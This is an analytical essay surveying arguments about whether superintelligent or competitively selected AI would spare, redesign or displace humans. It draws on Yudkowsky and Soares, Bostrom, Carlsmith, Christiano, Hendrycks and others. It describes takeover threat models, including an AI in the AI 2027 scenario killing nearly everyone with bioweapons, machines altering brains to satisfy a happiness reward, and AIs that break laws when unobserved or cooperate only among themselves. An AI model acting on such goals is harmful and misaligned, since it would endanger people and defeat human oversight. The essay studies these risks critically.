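A more hopeful idea is that a machine would protect people because they supply something very interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks once used for smartphone speech recognition, bases this hope on curiosity. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he postulates that an agent with no outside rewards should look for data that yield "progress in data compression". Compressing data means finding a shorter description that still reproduces them. For example, the agent can reduce a thousand alternating zeros and ones to a few words once it spots the pattern, and it earns a reward for spotting it. It earns nothing from television static, which has no pattern to find, or from a pattern it already knows.

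Human science and art fall between these extremes. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that Schmidhuber expected a machine seeking simple explanations to be fascinated by humans and protect them. Yudkowsky gave him a counterexample at a conference in 2009. The machine could build devices that each turn a short secret number, called a seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random, and then reveal the seed. Before the seed is revealed, the shortest known description of a million such digits is about a million digits long. Afterwards, a short program and the seed are enough. The machine could earn this reward far faster than by talking to people.

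A designer might prevent this trick by rewarding the machine only for discoveries about things it didn't make. But people would then have to be, and remain, a better source of discoveries than everything else in nature.

Schmidhuber doesn't expect machines to redesign people. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that AIs would be very interested in people as long as the machines didn't understand life and civilisation. This fits his definition of curiosity, since a machine can make no more progress on something it fully understands. He expects most AIs to leave for space, where there is far more sunlight, as he also explains in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. People would then be safe mostly because the machines had left.

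He also mocks the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. He says a brain produces about thirty watts, and keeping the person alive takes much more. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the film as the first step in their own argument.

### From symmetry to farms

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in people into something more symmetrical, though an optimist might expect it to keep people because their bodies are roughly symmetrical and they make symmetrical things such as car wheels.

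Even if the machine happened to like the particular symmetry of human bodies, as an optimist might suggest, the people alive today aren't the most symmetrical humans possible. The machine could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person or engineering improved ones. It could also support more of them with the same resources by storing them in something like a farm instead of letting them walk around.

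Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument applies equally to beauty or truth. They criticise xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, for planning to keep people safe by making its AI care about truth and curiosity. Free and healthy people are unlikely to be the most efficient source of truth or symmetry, even though truth sounds like a kinder goal.

The main comparison is with chickens. Farmers had no cheaper way to produce eggs than keeping hens, so they kept them in whatever conditions produced the most eggs for the least money. They also bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat. According to the supplement, some modern birds have breasts so huge that they can't walk.

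Published measurements support most of this. Martin Zuidhof and his team at the University of Alberta raised three strains of meat chicken on identical diets. One strain had not been selected for growth since 1957, another had not been since 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per gram of weight gained (first 42 days) | Feed per gram of breast meat (days 22 to 56) |
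| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 g | 9.4 g |

The commercial bird weighed more than four and a half times as much as the 1957 bird and needed a third as much feed for each gram of breast meat. The 1957 birds wasted some of their feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were. Since the diets were the same, the differences come mainly from 48 years of farmers and breeding companies choosing which birds would have chicks.

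Zuidhof's team didn't test how well the birds walked, though they saw changes in posture and warned about muscles and skeletons. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported walking scores for about 51,000 British meat chickens. At around 40 days old, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, so the supplement's claim is true of only a small minority.

Selection also changed what the birds want. A modern meat chicken has an almost insatiable appetite, and farmers have to ration the food of the birds they keep for breeding. Breeders selected for growth, and appetite increased with it. A machine that bred people for some output could also change their desires without aiming to.

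The chickens are good evidence of what happens when someone wants a product from a living creature, has no cheaper source, and cares little about the creature, but weaker evidence that a machine would ever be in that position with people. Farmers still keep chickens because nobody can yet make meat as cheaply without them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are trying to make beef without cows, and expect that there would be far fewer cows if people were better at rearranging atoms. A machine much better than people at chemistry might make what it wanted without using people.

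### The creatures in the office

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes redesigned humans. In its "race" ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. By 2035 there are bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", who sit in something like an office all day, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything. They exist because they satisfy some of the drives of an earlier AI, Agent-4.

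Such a drive could plausibly come from training. If developers reward a system when people approve of its work, it might come to pursue approval for its own sake, and the most dependable approval would come from creatures who can't help giving it. But this scenario describes one of many possible futures. It is also a less clear case of redesign than it seems, because Consensus-1 scans its victims' brains and stores the copies, but makes new creatures rather than turning living people into them.

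### Orders to keep people safe

A machine ordered to protect people can't replace them, because it would then have no one to protect. This makes Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" a better illustration of redesign than most discussions of superintelligence. Robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with one directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over all the work and forbid anything that might hurt someone, and before long the residents have almost nothing left to do.

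The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, built them to prevent war. He tries to destroy the machinery that controls them, but they stop him and operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. The main character, Underhill, learns to tell them he is perfectly happy, because he knows they operate on the brains of people who aren't.

The humanoids never act out of malice, and they make no mistakes by their own standard. Once they have taken away the dangerous tools, much of the remaining harm is the misery of people with nothing to do. Giving people back their risky lives would relieve that misery, but an operation relieves it without the risk. The directive protects people's bodies but not their control over their own lives. It also tells the humanoids to obey, but this doesn't help because they refuse any order that might lead to harm.

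### Orders to make people happy

In 2001 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that could recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then have human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with this reward might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that such an advanced machine would recognise emotions better than people do, and that even people can tell a molecular smiley from a happy human. Yudkowsky answered that recognising the difference isn't enough. The training examples might fit "happy person" and "smiling shape" equally well, so a machine could learn to pursue smiling shapes even if it could tell the two apart.

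Suppose the reward counts only living people who really are happy, as Hibbard wants. That excludes the molecular faces, but not drugs or surgery. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and another that is told to make people happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The stricter definition of happiness keeps people alive but gives the machine a reason to alter them, because it can make a person happier by changing their brain as well as by improving their life. If the machine is good at surgery, changing the brain may be quicker.

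In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of their brains would press a lever over and over to get another pulse of current. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that such stimulation may produce wanting more than pleasure. If he is right, a machine that measured happiness by how eagerly people sought the next pulse could leave everyone craving something they didn't enjoy.

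### Hedonium

The machine might instead be told to produce as much happiness as possible, no matter who feels it. A machine with that objective would have no special use for people. It would look for *hedonium*, a hypothetical arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A human body at rest uses roughly 100 watts. If hedonium needed only one watt to produce as much pleasure as a very happy person feels, the energy that keeps one person alive would support about a hundred times as much pleasure.

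Some utilitarians accept this outcome. They believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that it counts equally wherever it occurs. On their view, keeping one happy person when the same resources could produce a hundred times as much pleasure is like curing one patient with money that could have cured a hundred. If someone objects that hedonium has no friends and makes no discoveries, these utilitarians can answer that friendship and discovery were good only because people enjoyed them. Anyone who finds the conclusion monstrous has to reject one of their two beliefs, and many people take it as a reason to deny that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

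Even a convinced hedonist has reason to hesitate, because nobody knows which arrangements of matter feel pleasure. A machine with a mistaken theory of consciousness could replace every person with something that felt nothing. Bostrom also describes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The hedonist would give up only about one galaxy in a hundred billion.

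### How narrow the case is

If a machine redesigns people to get a product from them, the redesign tends to be temporary, lasting only until the machine finds a way to make the product without people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect even a temporary redesign. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they treat survival scenarios as niche and think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

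Yudkowsky and Soares may underestimate how often a machine's objective would involve people. Companies train current AI models to follow instructions and satisfy users, so a goal that forms during training is more likely to concern people's approval or contentment than a goal picked at random. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they accept that this training makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but deny that a machine that has learned words like "kindness" will pursue what people mean by them. That gives us reason to doubt that AI will be kind, but not to think it will be indifferent to people. It could instead have a distorted goal about people, which is the kind of goal that could lead it to redesign them.

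### Whether a little care would be enough

A superintelligence might lose very little by leaving people alone, but that protects them only if it cares about them at least slightly. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers a machine that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give you that just because you ask.

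Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI might care about people at least slightly, meaning it would have a small willingness to help whatever weaker creatures exist get what they want. He argued this with Nate Soares in 2023, in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thinks humans collectively would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on helping such creatures. Since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, he finds it strange to be confident that AI would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else.

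He added that kindness wasn't a goal of evolution, whereas AI systems learn from the writings of people who are often kind, in a setting that usually rewards kindness to humans. He argued that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely one of them is to be kind. Selection would be unlikely to remove a weak preference for kindness, because acting on it takes almost no resources.

The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. A trillionth of that is roughly twenty times the power humanity now uses, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that gave people a trillionth of the Sun's output could therefore power a comfortable settlement, but not keep the whole planet lit. A billionth would supply as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, with more than half left over.

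Soares agreed that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way. It might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. It might have to decide whether a baby's preferences include growing up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted.

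Christiano answered that ordinary kindness is less strange than this. If the creatures you are trying to help hate what you are doing, you try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence. He thought a helper could avoid doing something people regard as no better than murder without a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

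During the discussion with Christiano, Soares moved slightly towards the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky compare such an AI with conservationists who would remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some changes of its own. Another participant expected that an AI that cared about something human-like would care about an exaggerated ideal that living people would fail to match.

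Christiano does not think slight care would make people safe either. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he explains that people could die in a conflict during the takeover, or because the AI had other preferences, such as spite, that outweighed its kindness. He disagreed with Soares mainly about whether to expect indifference by default.

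Human history offers some evidence for both. People are fond of dogs, and have bred pugs that struggle to breathe, but dogs, unlike people, can't explain what they would prefer. From the 1880s until the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools meant to make them live like other Canadians. Many officials believed they were helping, and they carried on when parents objected. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have fired arrows at people who tried to land. The Indian government spends very little on the islanders and has never got close enough to learn much about what they want, except to be left alone.

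## Whether competition removes what people value

Competition could drive the slow meal round out of a town's care homes even if every manager wanted to keep it and no machine had a bad objective. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, concluded that such a process, if nobody stopped it, might remove everything people care about while technology and wealth kept advancing.

Bostrom argues that evolution won't necessarily go on producing better things just because it has produced minds and then civilisation. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution went well, so its record on Earth is weak evidence of how reliable it is. Even a reliable trend can end. He claims only that nobody has strong reason to rule out the outcomes he describes, not that they will happen.

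### All work and no fun

Both of his scenarios involve *mind uploading*, a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An uploaded person could copy herself almost instantly.

In the first scenario, an uploaded accountant stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist program sells it more cheaply. Later she outsources language, and then decisions about her personal life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves are less productive, so over time the others displace them. The economy may end up as a web of specialised modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society", because it would have enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it.

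Bostrom suggests that competition might not break minds into separate modules, because an arithmetic module, for example, may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. In that case, the most efficient package of modules could be about the size of a human mind. Economists explain why firms exist in a similar way, since buying every service separately has its own costs. But human minds are packages that suit human neurons, and Bostrom finds no compelling reason to expect the same package to be the most efficient once programs can copy modules at will.

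In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, sport and conversation because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. The same tastes might handicap an upload competing for computer time.

Modern life gives a misleading impression of how much room competition leaves for what people value. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, as a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because people have had few children, and had them slowly, while economies grew faster than populations. Copying uploaded minds would remove both limits. If a population of uploads doubled every week, it would be 1,024 times as large after ten weeks, and even if the economy doubled in that time, each upload would have 1/512 of its original income. Copying would slow only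 when incomes were too low to pay for more copies.

### Whether showing off would save art

People also dance, write poems and throw parties to impress one another, and a display that is hard to fake is useful to the person making it. A peacock's tail is such a display, because only a healthy peacock can maintain one. If future minds still had to prove their quality, play and art might survive as ways of doing so.

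Bostrom doubts that display would preserve what people value. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds might also have easier ways to prove their abilities. A bank prefers to see a borrower's accounts rather than his expensive watch, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that mind would not need to write a sonnet to show its talent. The displays that did survive might not be worth having. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs, on the Pacific coast of North America, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

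A little evidence suggests that the form of competition matters. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which agents built on language models competed either to survive or to reproduce. Under moderate pressure to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions. When every agent survived but only some reproduced, the attacks stopped. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of courtship, so the result may reflect that writing more than what selection favours. Still, it suggests that sexual competition, which copying would remove, could be one of the gentler kinds.

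### Two ways to lose

A species can lose a competition by dying out when its rivals take the resources it needs. Bostrom points out that it can also lose while surviving and even prospering, if its share of everything keeps shrinking. He calls agents that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake *eudaemonic agents*. Suppose a group of them starts out as rich as a group that does nothing but work. The working group grows 5% richer each year, while the eudaemonic group grows only 4% richer because its members spend time on music and friends. The eudaemonic group keeps getting richer, but its share of the two groups' wealth shrinks.

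| Years | Slower group's wealth | Faster group's wealth | Slower group's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 51 | 132 | 28% |
| 200 | 2,551 | 17,293 | 13% |
| 500 | 329 million | 39 billion | 0.8% |

After 500 years the musicians are richer than ever but own less than 1% of the world. Bostrom still considers this a disaster, because the workers have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more music and friendship. Someone who cares only about how well the existing musicians live may find little to regret.

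That reassurance depends on growth that can't last. Land and sunlight don't increase by 4% a year. If the two groups bid for the same land, a group with 0.8% of the money can expect to get about 0.8% of the land. The second way of losing then starts to turn into the first. Bostrom also doubts that the slower group could defend its property forever against neighbours more than a hundred times as rich.

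### Taxes, subsidies and a single power

Preventing ruthless competitors from arising could protect what people value, but it would be difficult. Bostrom thinks error-checking could stop accidental changes when minds copy themselves, but minds also change as they learn and combine with others. Preventing every dangerous change might require stopping all change in society. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and he sees no decent way to get rid of them.

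He therefore prefers to change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. This would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns, while a ban would be wasteful because much outsourcing is useful. Consumer choice alone would probably not sustain these minds. Powerful competitors might rob eudaemonic agents or get unfair laws passed, and some of those agents' descendants might lose interest in anything but work. Even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each might spend nothing on it because one contribution makes no difference.

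The table also illustrates a serious weakness of such a tax. A country that taxes outsourcing may grow at 4% while its untaxed neighbour grows at 5%. If its leaders expect to be overtaken, they may abandon the tax long before that happens. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process permanently.

His definition of a singleton includes a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces, as long as no competitor remains outside the rules. He admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

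### Fish farms and stripped-down molecules

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this kind of trap famous in 2014 with *Meditations on Moloch*, named after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and eventually every farm earns nothing again.

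Alexander argues that competitors will sacrifice anything they can exchange for an advantage, and that once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off, as when farmers pollute a lake that they all want clean. He gives four reasons why the world isn't already much worse: resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits (even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves sleep), firms and politicians often compete by pleasing people, and people can coordinate.

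*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) discusses the limits of bodies. It begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or make a protein coat, and strands that lost the instructions for doing so copied themselves faster. Sotala says that the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 over 74 generations. Spiegelman's own paper reported a smaller loss by then, 83%, but it supports the same point.

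Sotala argues that human nature survives partly because people can't get rid of it. They can't merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy their best workers. If technology lifts these limits, someone will use it, and people who decline may lose out to those who accept. He expects attempts to build a singleton, a single world authority that could restrain this competition, to fail.

Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove what an environment no longer requires, but not which parts of a mind a future economy could do without. Selection in his dish favored only fast copying, whereas a mind that has to trade, negotiate and solve new problems may need much more than speed.

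### Selection that nobody notices

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection also applies to AI systems. It requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers abandon some and copy others. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI that will break the law when it won't be caught gives its company more options than one that never will.

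Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested part of this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They put twenty agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but every *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model wrote, cost one unit. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded versions of the most profitable agents' prompts.

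| | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but these models get long multiplications right by writing out the working. The charge for tokens therefore destroyed accuracy, although nobody charged the agents for being accurate. The agents never learned the payment rule or whether they had answered correctly, so they can't have been scheming. Random rewording doesn't explain the loss either, since if anything it raised accuracy.

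Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task where they already knew that accuracy depends on length, and a real customer would eventually notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The market that fined mistakes also produced the result a customer would want. So the experiment supports only the claim that competition can remove something people value if keeping it adds to costs and the market doesn't reward it. One example is conversation in a care home whose customers compare only prices.

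Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the comparison between AI and living things. An organism has to maintain itself or die, and its drives come from that struggle. Language models produce things for other people and get their goals from users' prompts, so he thinks they have no drive to survive or dominate. This is a good objection to the idea that selection has already made chatbots power-hungry, but a weaker one to the competition argument, because selection changed the agents in the arithmetic market even though they had no drive to survive either.

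### When institutions no longer need people

Bostrom's uploads are a long way off, if they ever come. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how competition could do similar damage through existing companies, governments and culture. It argues that these institutions have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, who spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

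AI could weaken this dependence without any system rebelling. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. In culture, an ideology that ruins its human believers eventually dies out because it needs them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit. The authors expect trouble in one area to make the others worse. For example, companies could use money from automation to lobby for laws that favour more automation.

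Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or a state income while machines make most of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

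Good treatment doesn't depend entirely on being needed. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again, though pensioners vote and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners. Norway gets a large part of its revenue from oil and has remained a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that institutions can keep serving people they don't need if the habits and laws are already strong, but they don't show that those habits would survive if hardly anyone was needed.

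### Races that an agreement could stop

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several questions that people usually treat as one. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents direct it out of love, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually lose to machine labour at almost everything. But parents don't have to be good guards themselves. In principle, AI systems directed by human values could do the competing, and people could spend the proceeds on things that don't help anyone compete.

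That answers part of Bostrom's argument, because a musician who owns shares in an outsourcing company doesn't have to outsource her own mind. This answer assumes that the machines do what she wants, which Carlsmith grants to see what problems would remain.

Some of it would come from races that leave everyone worse off. Two countries may each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Groups racing to settle space might burn most of what they find along the way. The fish farms face the same problem. Everyone would gain from an agreement, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and enforcing promises would help.

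He worries more about failures of the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's methods and so have no built-in disadvantage. The assumption is often plausible. Someone who wants money to build hospitals and someone who wants it to make paperclips can run identical factories and differ only in how they spend the profits.

A power-maximiser, which wants resources for their own sake, might use methods that nobody else would want to copy. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let a fleet reach the next one 1% faster. The hospital builder and the paperclip maker would both refuse, because they want something left to build with, and they could agree not to race. The power-maximiser has no reason to join them, because it only wants to consume as fast as possible. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts", but regretted the word by the end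 of the talk.

Competition may also work against more ordinary human traits. A trader who won't lie may lose to one who will. People have fragile bodies that someone has to protect, which may put them at a disadvantage. Agents that never stop to ask whether they are making a mistake may act before those that do.

Carlsmith concedes that he is choosing the most awkward rival from all possible sets of values, and no one has shown that such a rival will appear. The damage it could do also depends on unknown facts about war in space. One reader of the talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack, and so thought ignoring power-maximisers would lose about a fifth of the future's value.

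Stopping such machines would mean forbidding people to create them, and perhaps limiting reproduction, expansion or military power as well. The enforcers would have to watch for violations everywhere, including among their own allies. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The enforcers might become tyrants, or prevent discoveries that would have improved life. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, but he doesn't claim to know how to make that control safe. His position is close to Bostrom's, but he pays more attention to how control could go wrong.

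### What competition built

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave the main argument against this view in a talk in December 2025. He asked how ruthless competition could have produced people if it destroys everything they value. Ocean plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, others do well by exploiting its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

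Millidge thinks human values have a similar origin. Affection helps animals keep useful partners, play and curiosity help them learn, and anger deters cheating. Even envy has a use, because it turns a group against any member who becomes too powerful. People use ideas such as fairness and duty to teach each new generation to cooperate. Competing AI systems might develop similar values for the same reasons.

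A standard example from game theory shows how selfish agents can come to cooperate. Two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a trader who has been cheated never deals honestly with that partner again. Cheating then gains 2 today and loses 2 at every later meeting, so honesty is the better choice if the traders expect more than one later meeting on average. This holds when the chance of another meeting is above one half each time.

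Cooperation of this kind arises only under certain conditions. Millidge listed them and acknowledged which ones AI systems might not meet.

| Condition | Why it helps | What might change among AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | One system becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with each other | Both sides have something to lose | Each system wants only one thing, and the others are in its way |
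| Cheating that others can catch and punish | Honesty and loyalty are worth having | Systems read each other's minds, so nobody can cheat and nobody needs those values |
| Memory and repeated meetings | A cheat loses later business | Probably better than among people |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | So good that separate systems merge into one |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "don't steal" | A system calculates every time whether stealing would pay |

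*Against Coercion* (2026) expresses a similar hope that AI systems could inherit human-like morality or find it rational to adopt. It attaches a similar condition, that cooperation must remain mutually beneficial.

Readers of Millidge's talk raised several objections. One was that AI systems might trust and help one another but leave people out. One reader said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another distinguished valuing cooperation for its own sake from cooperating because it is useful. An agent that cooperates because it is useful will betray its partner as soon as circumstances change, so it isn't offering friendship. A third thought that evolution could have given social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

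The objection about friendship seems the most damaging. Competition did produce people who love their friends for their own sake, but those people couldn't calculate when to stop loving them. In the last row of the table, Millidge admits that more capable minds might behave differently. In reply to his critics, he also agreed that competition doesn't always produce good things, and that the cooperation it produces might not include humans.

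Hendrycks explains why cooperation might not extend to humans. Reciprocity lasts only as long as each side has something to offer. If a later deal with a human is worth nothing to a machine, the machine loses nothing by cheating today. He notes that people cooperate with one another far more than they do with ravens. Natural selection can also favour groups whose members help each other, but a group made up only of AI systems might do better than one that includes humans.

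### When it pays a machine to help

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when he would be right. In their model, dependence alone isn't enough to make AI systems treat people well. If helpful AI systems make humanity richer, and humanity then supports all AI systems alike, the unhelpful ones get the same support without giving up anything to help.

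Helping people can benefit AI systems if it works as insurance. Copies of one AI system share software and computers, so a single fault can disable all of them, and people may choose to repair the copies that have been useful. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each selfish copy becomes three in a normal year and each helpful copy becomes two. One year in ten, every copy fails, and people restore all the helpful copies and none of the selfish ones. A purely selfish family of copies dies out in the first bad year, while a purely helpful family grows by a factor of about 1.87 a year in the long run. The mixture that grows fastest in the long run is 30% helpful, at a factor of about 2.17 a year.

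| Selfish copies that recover from a failure anyway | Helpful share that grows fastest |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 25% or more | None |

Selfish copies affect this calculation in the same way whether they repair themselves or people restore them by mistake. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helpfulness at all if people's accuracy in choosing what to restore falls below a certain threshold. The same happens if machine independence rises above a certain level, even if people choose perfectly.

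They also expect both conditions to weaken. AI systems gain by learning to repair themselves. Checking which systems deserve repair takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Some helpfulness is also not necessarily enough. In the first row of the table, 70% of the copies still do nothing for anyone, and in the model a population like that can drive humanity into decline. The model reduces AI behaviour to two types and human influence mostly to repairs, so its value is in showing what a hopeful argument like Millidge's has to assume about people's role in the bargain.

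### Whether consciousness is inefficient

Bostrom's first scenario becomes much more likely if unconscious systems can do everything that conscious ones do, and at lower cost. He doesn't claim to know that they can, but relies on the possibility that specialised modules would outcompete whole minds, and on the common assumption that a company isn't conscious, however cleverly it behaves.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Losing the Future*, another page of their online supplement. Their best guess, which they stress is a guess, is that consciousness will prove "entirely unnecessary from the standpoint of efficiency". Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, and feeling pleasure or pain would not have improved its play. They add that researchers who learn how some kind of thinking works usually find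 new ways of doing it besides the human one.

Carlsmith is less sure, because consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and the world and can reflect on its own thoughts. A power-maximiser would have to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so it would probably need such a mind. In that case, even a world of power-maximisers would contain a lot of conscious experience, though perhaps not much joy.

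Deep Blue doesn't show whether efficient machines would be conscious, because it had no need to think about itself. The evolution of conscious animals doesn't show this either, since consciousness may be useful only to brains built from neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if Carlsmith is right, consciousness could survive but become rare. If the best kind of self-reflection is always conscious, a machine that wanted titanium cubes would still have little reason to spend most of its energy on self-reflection.

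The surest protection would be for powerful agents to want conscious beings to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares's rough guess is that a superintelligence has a significantly less than 50% chance of caring about consciousness, and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences. If some agents did want conscious beings to exist, competition would still matter because it would affect whether those agents kept any power.

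### Goals that competition can't change

Competition may stop shaping values once agents can protect their goals. In the past, values changed because people died and because parents and rulers could never pass on their own values exactly. An AI system might copy its goals exactly and check every successor for errors. Bostrom suggests that an uploaded mind could also appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse any change it would have rejected beforehand.

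An agent like that could put off what it values, so competition would determine how it lived in the meantime but not how it finally used its wealth. The musicians in the growth example lose ground because they spend time on music every year. If they instead worked as hard as their rivals for 500 years, and were certain of still loving music at the end, they would keep half the world and could then play as much as they liked.

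Some writers doubt that the separation would ever be complete, because an agent that checks each new design to protect its goals has to wait, while one that accepts any kind of powerful successor can try the design at once. Empires faced the same choice when they founded colonies that might rebel. The reckless agent's advantage would be greatest where there was new territory to claim or a new kind of mind to build, and smallest once conditions were stable. Selection could also continue among the parts of a singleton.

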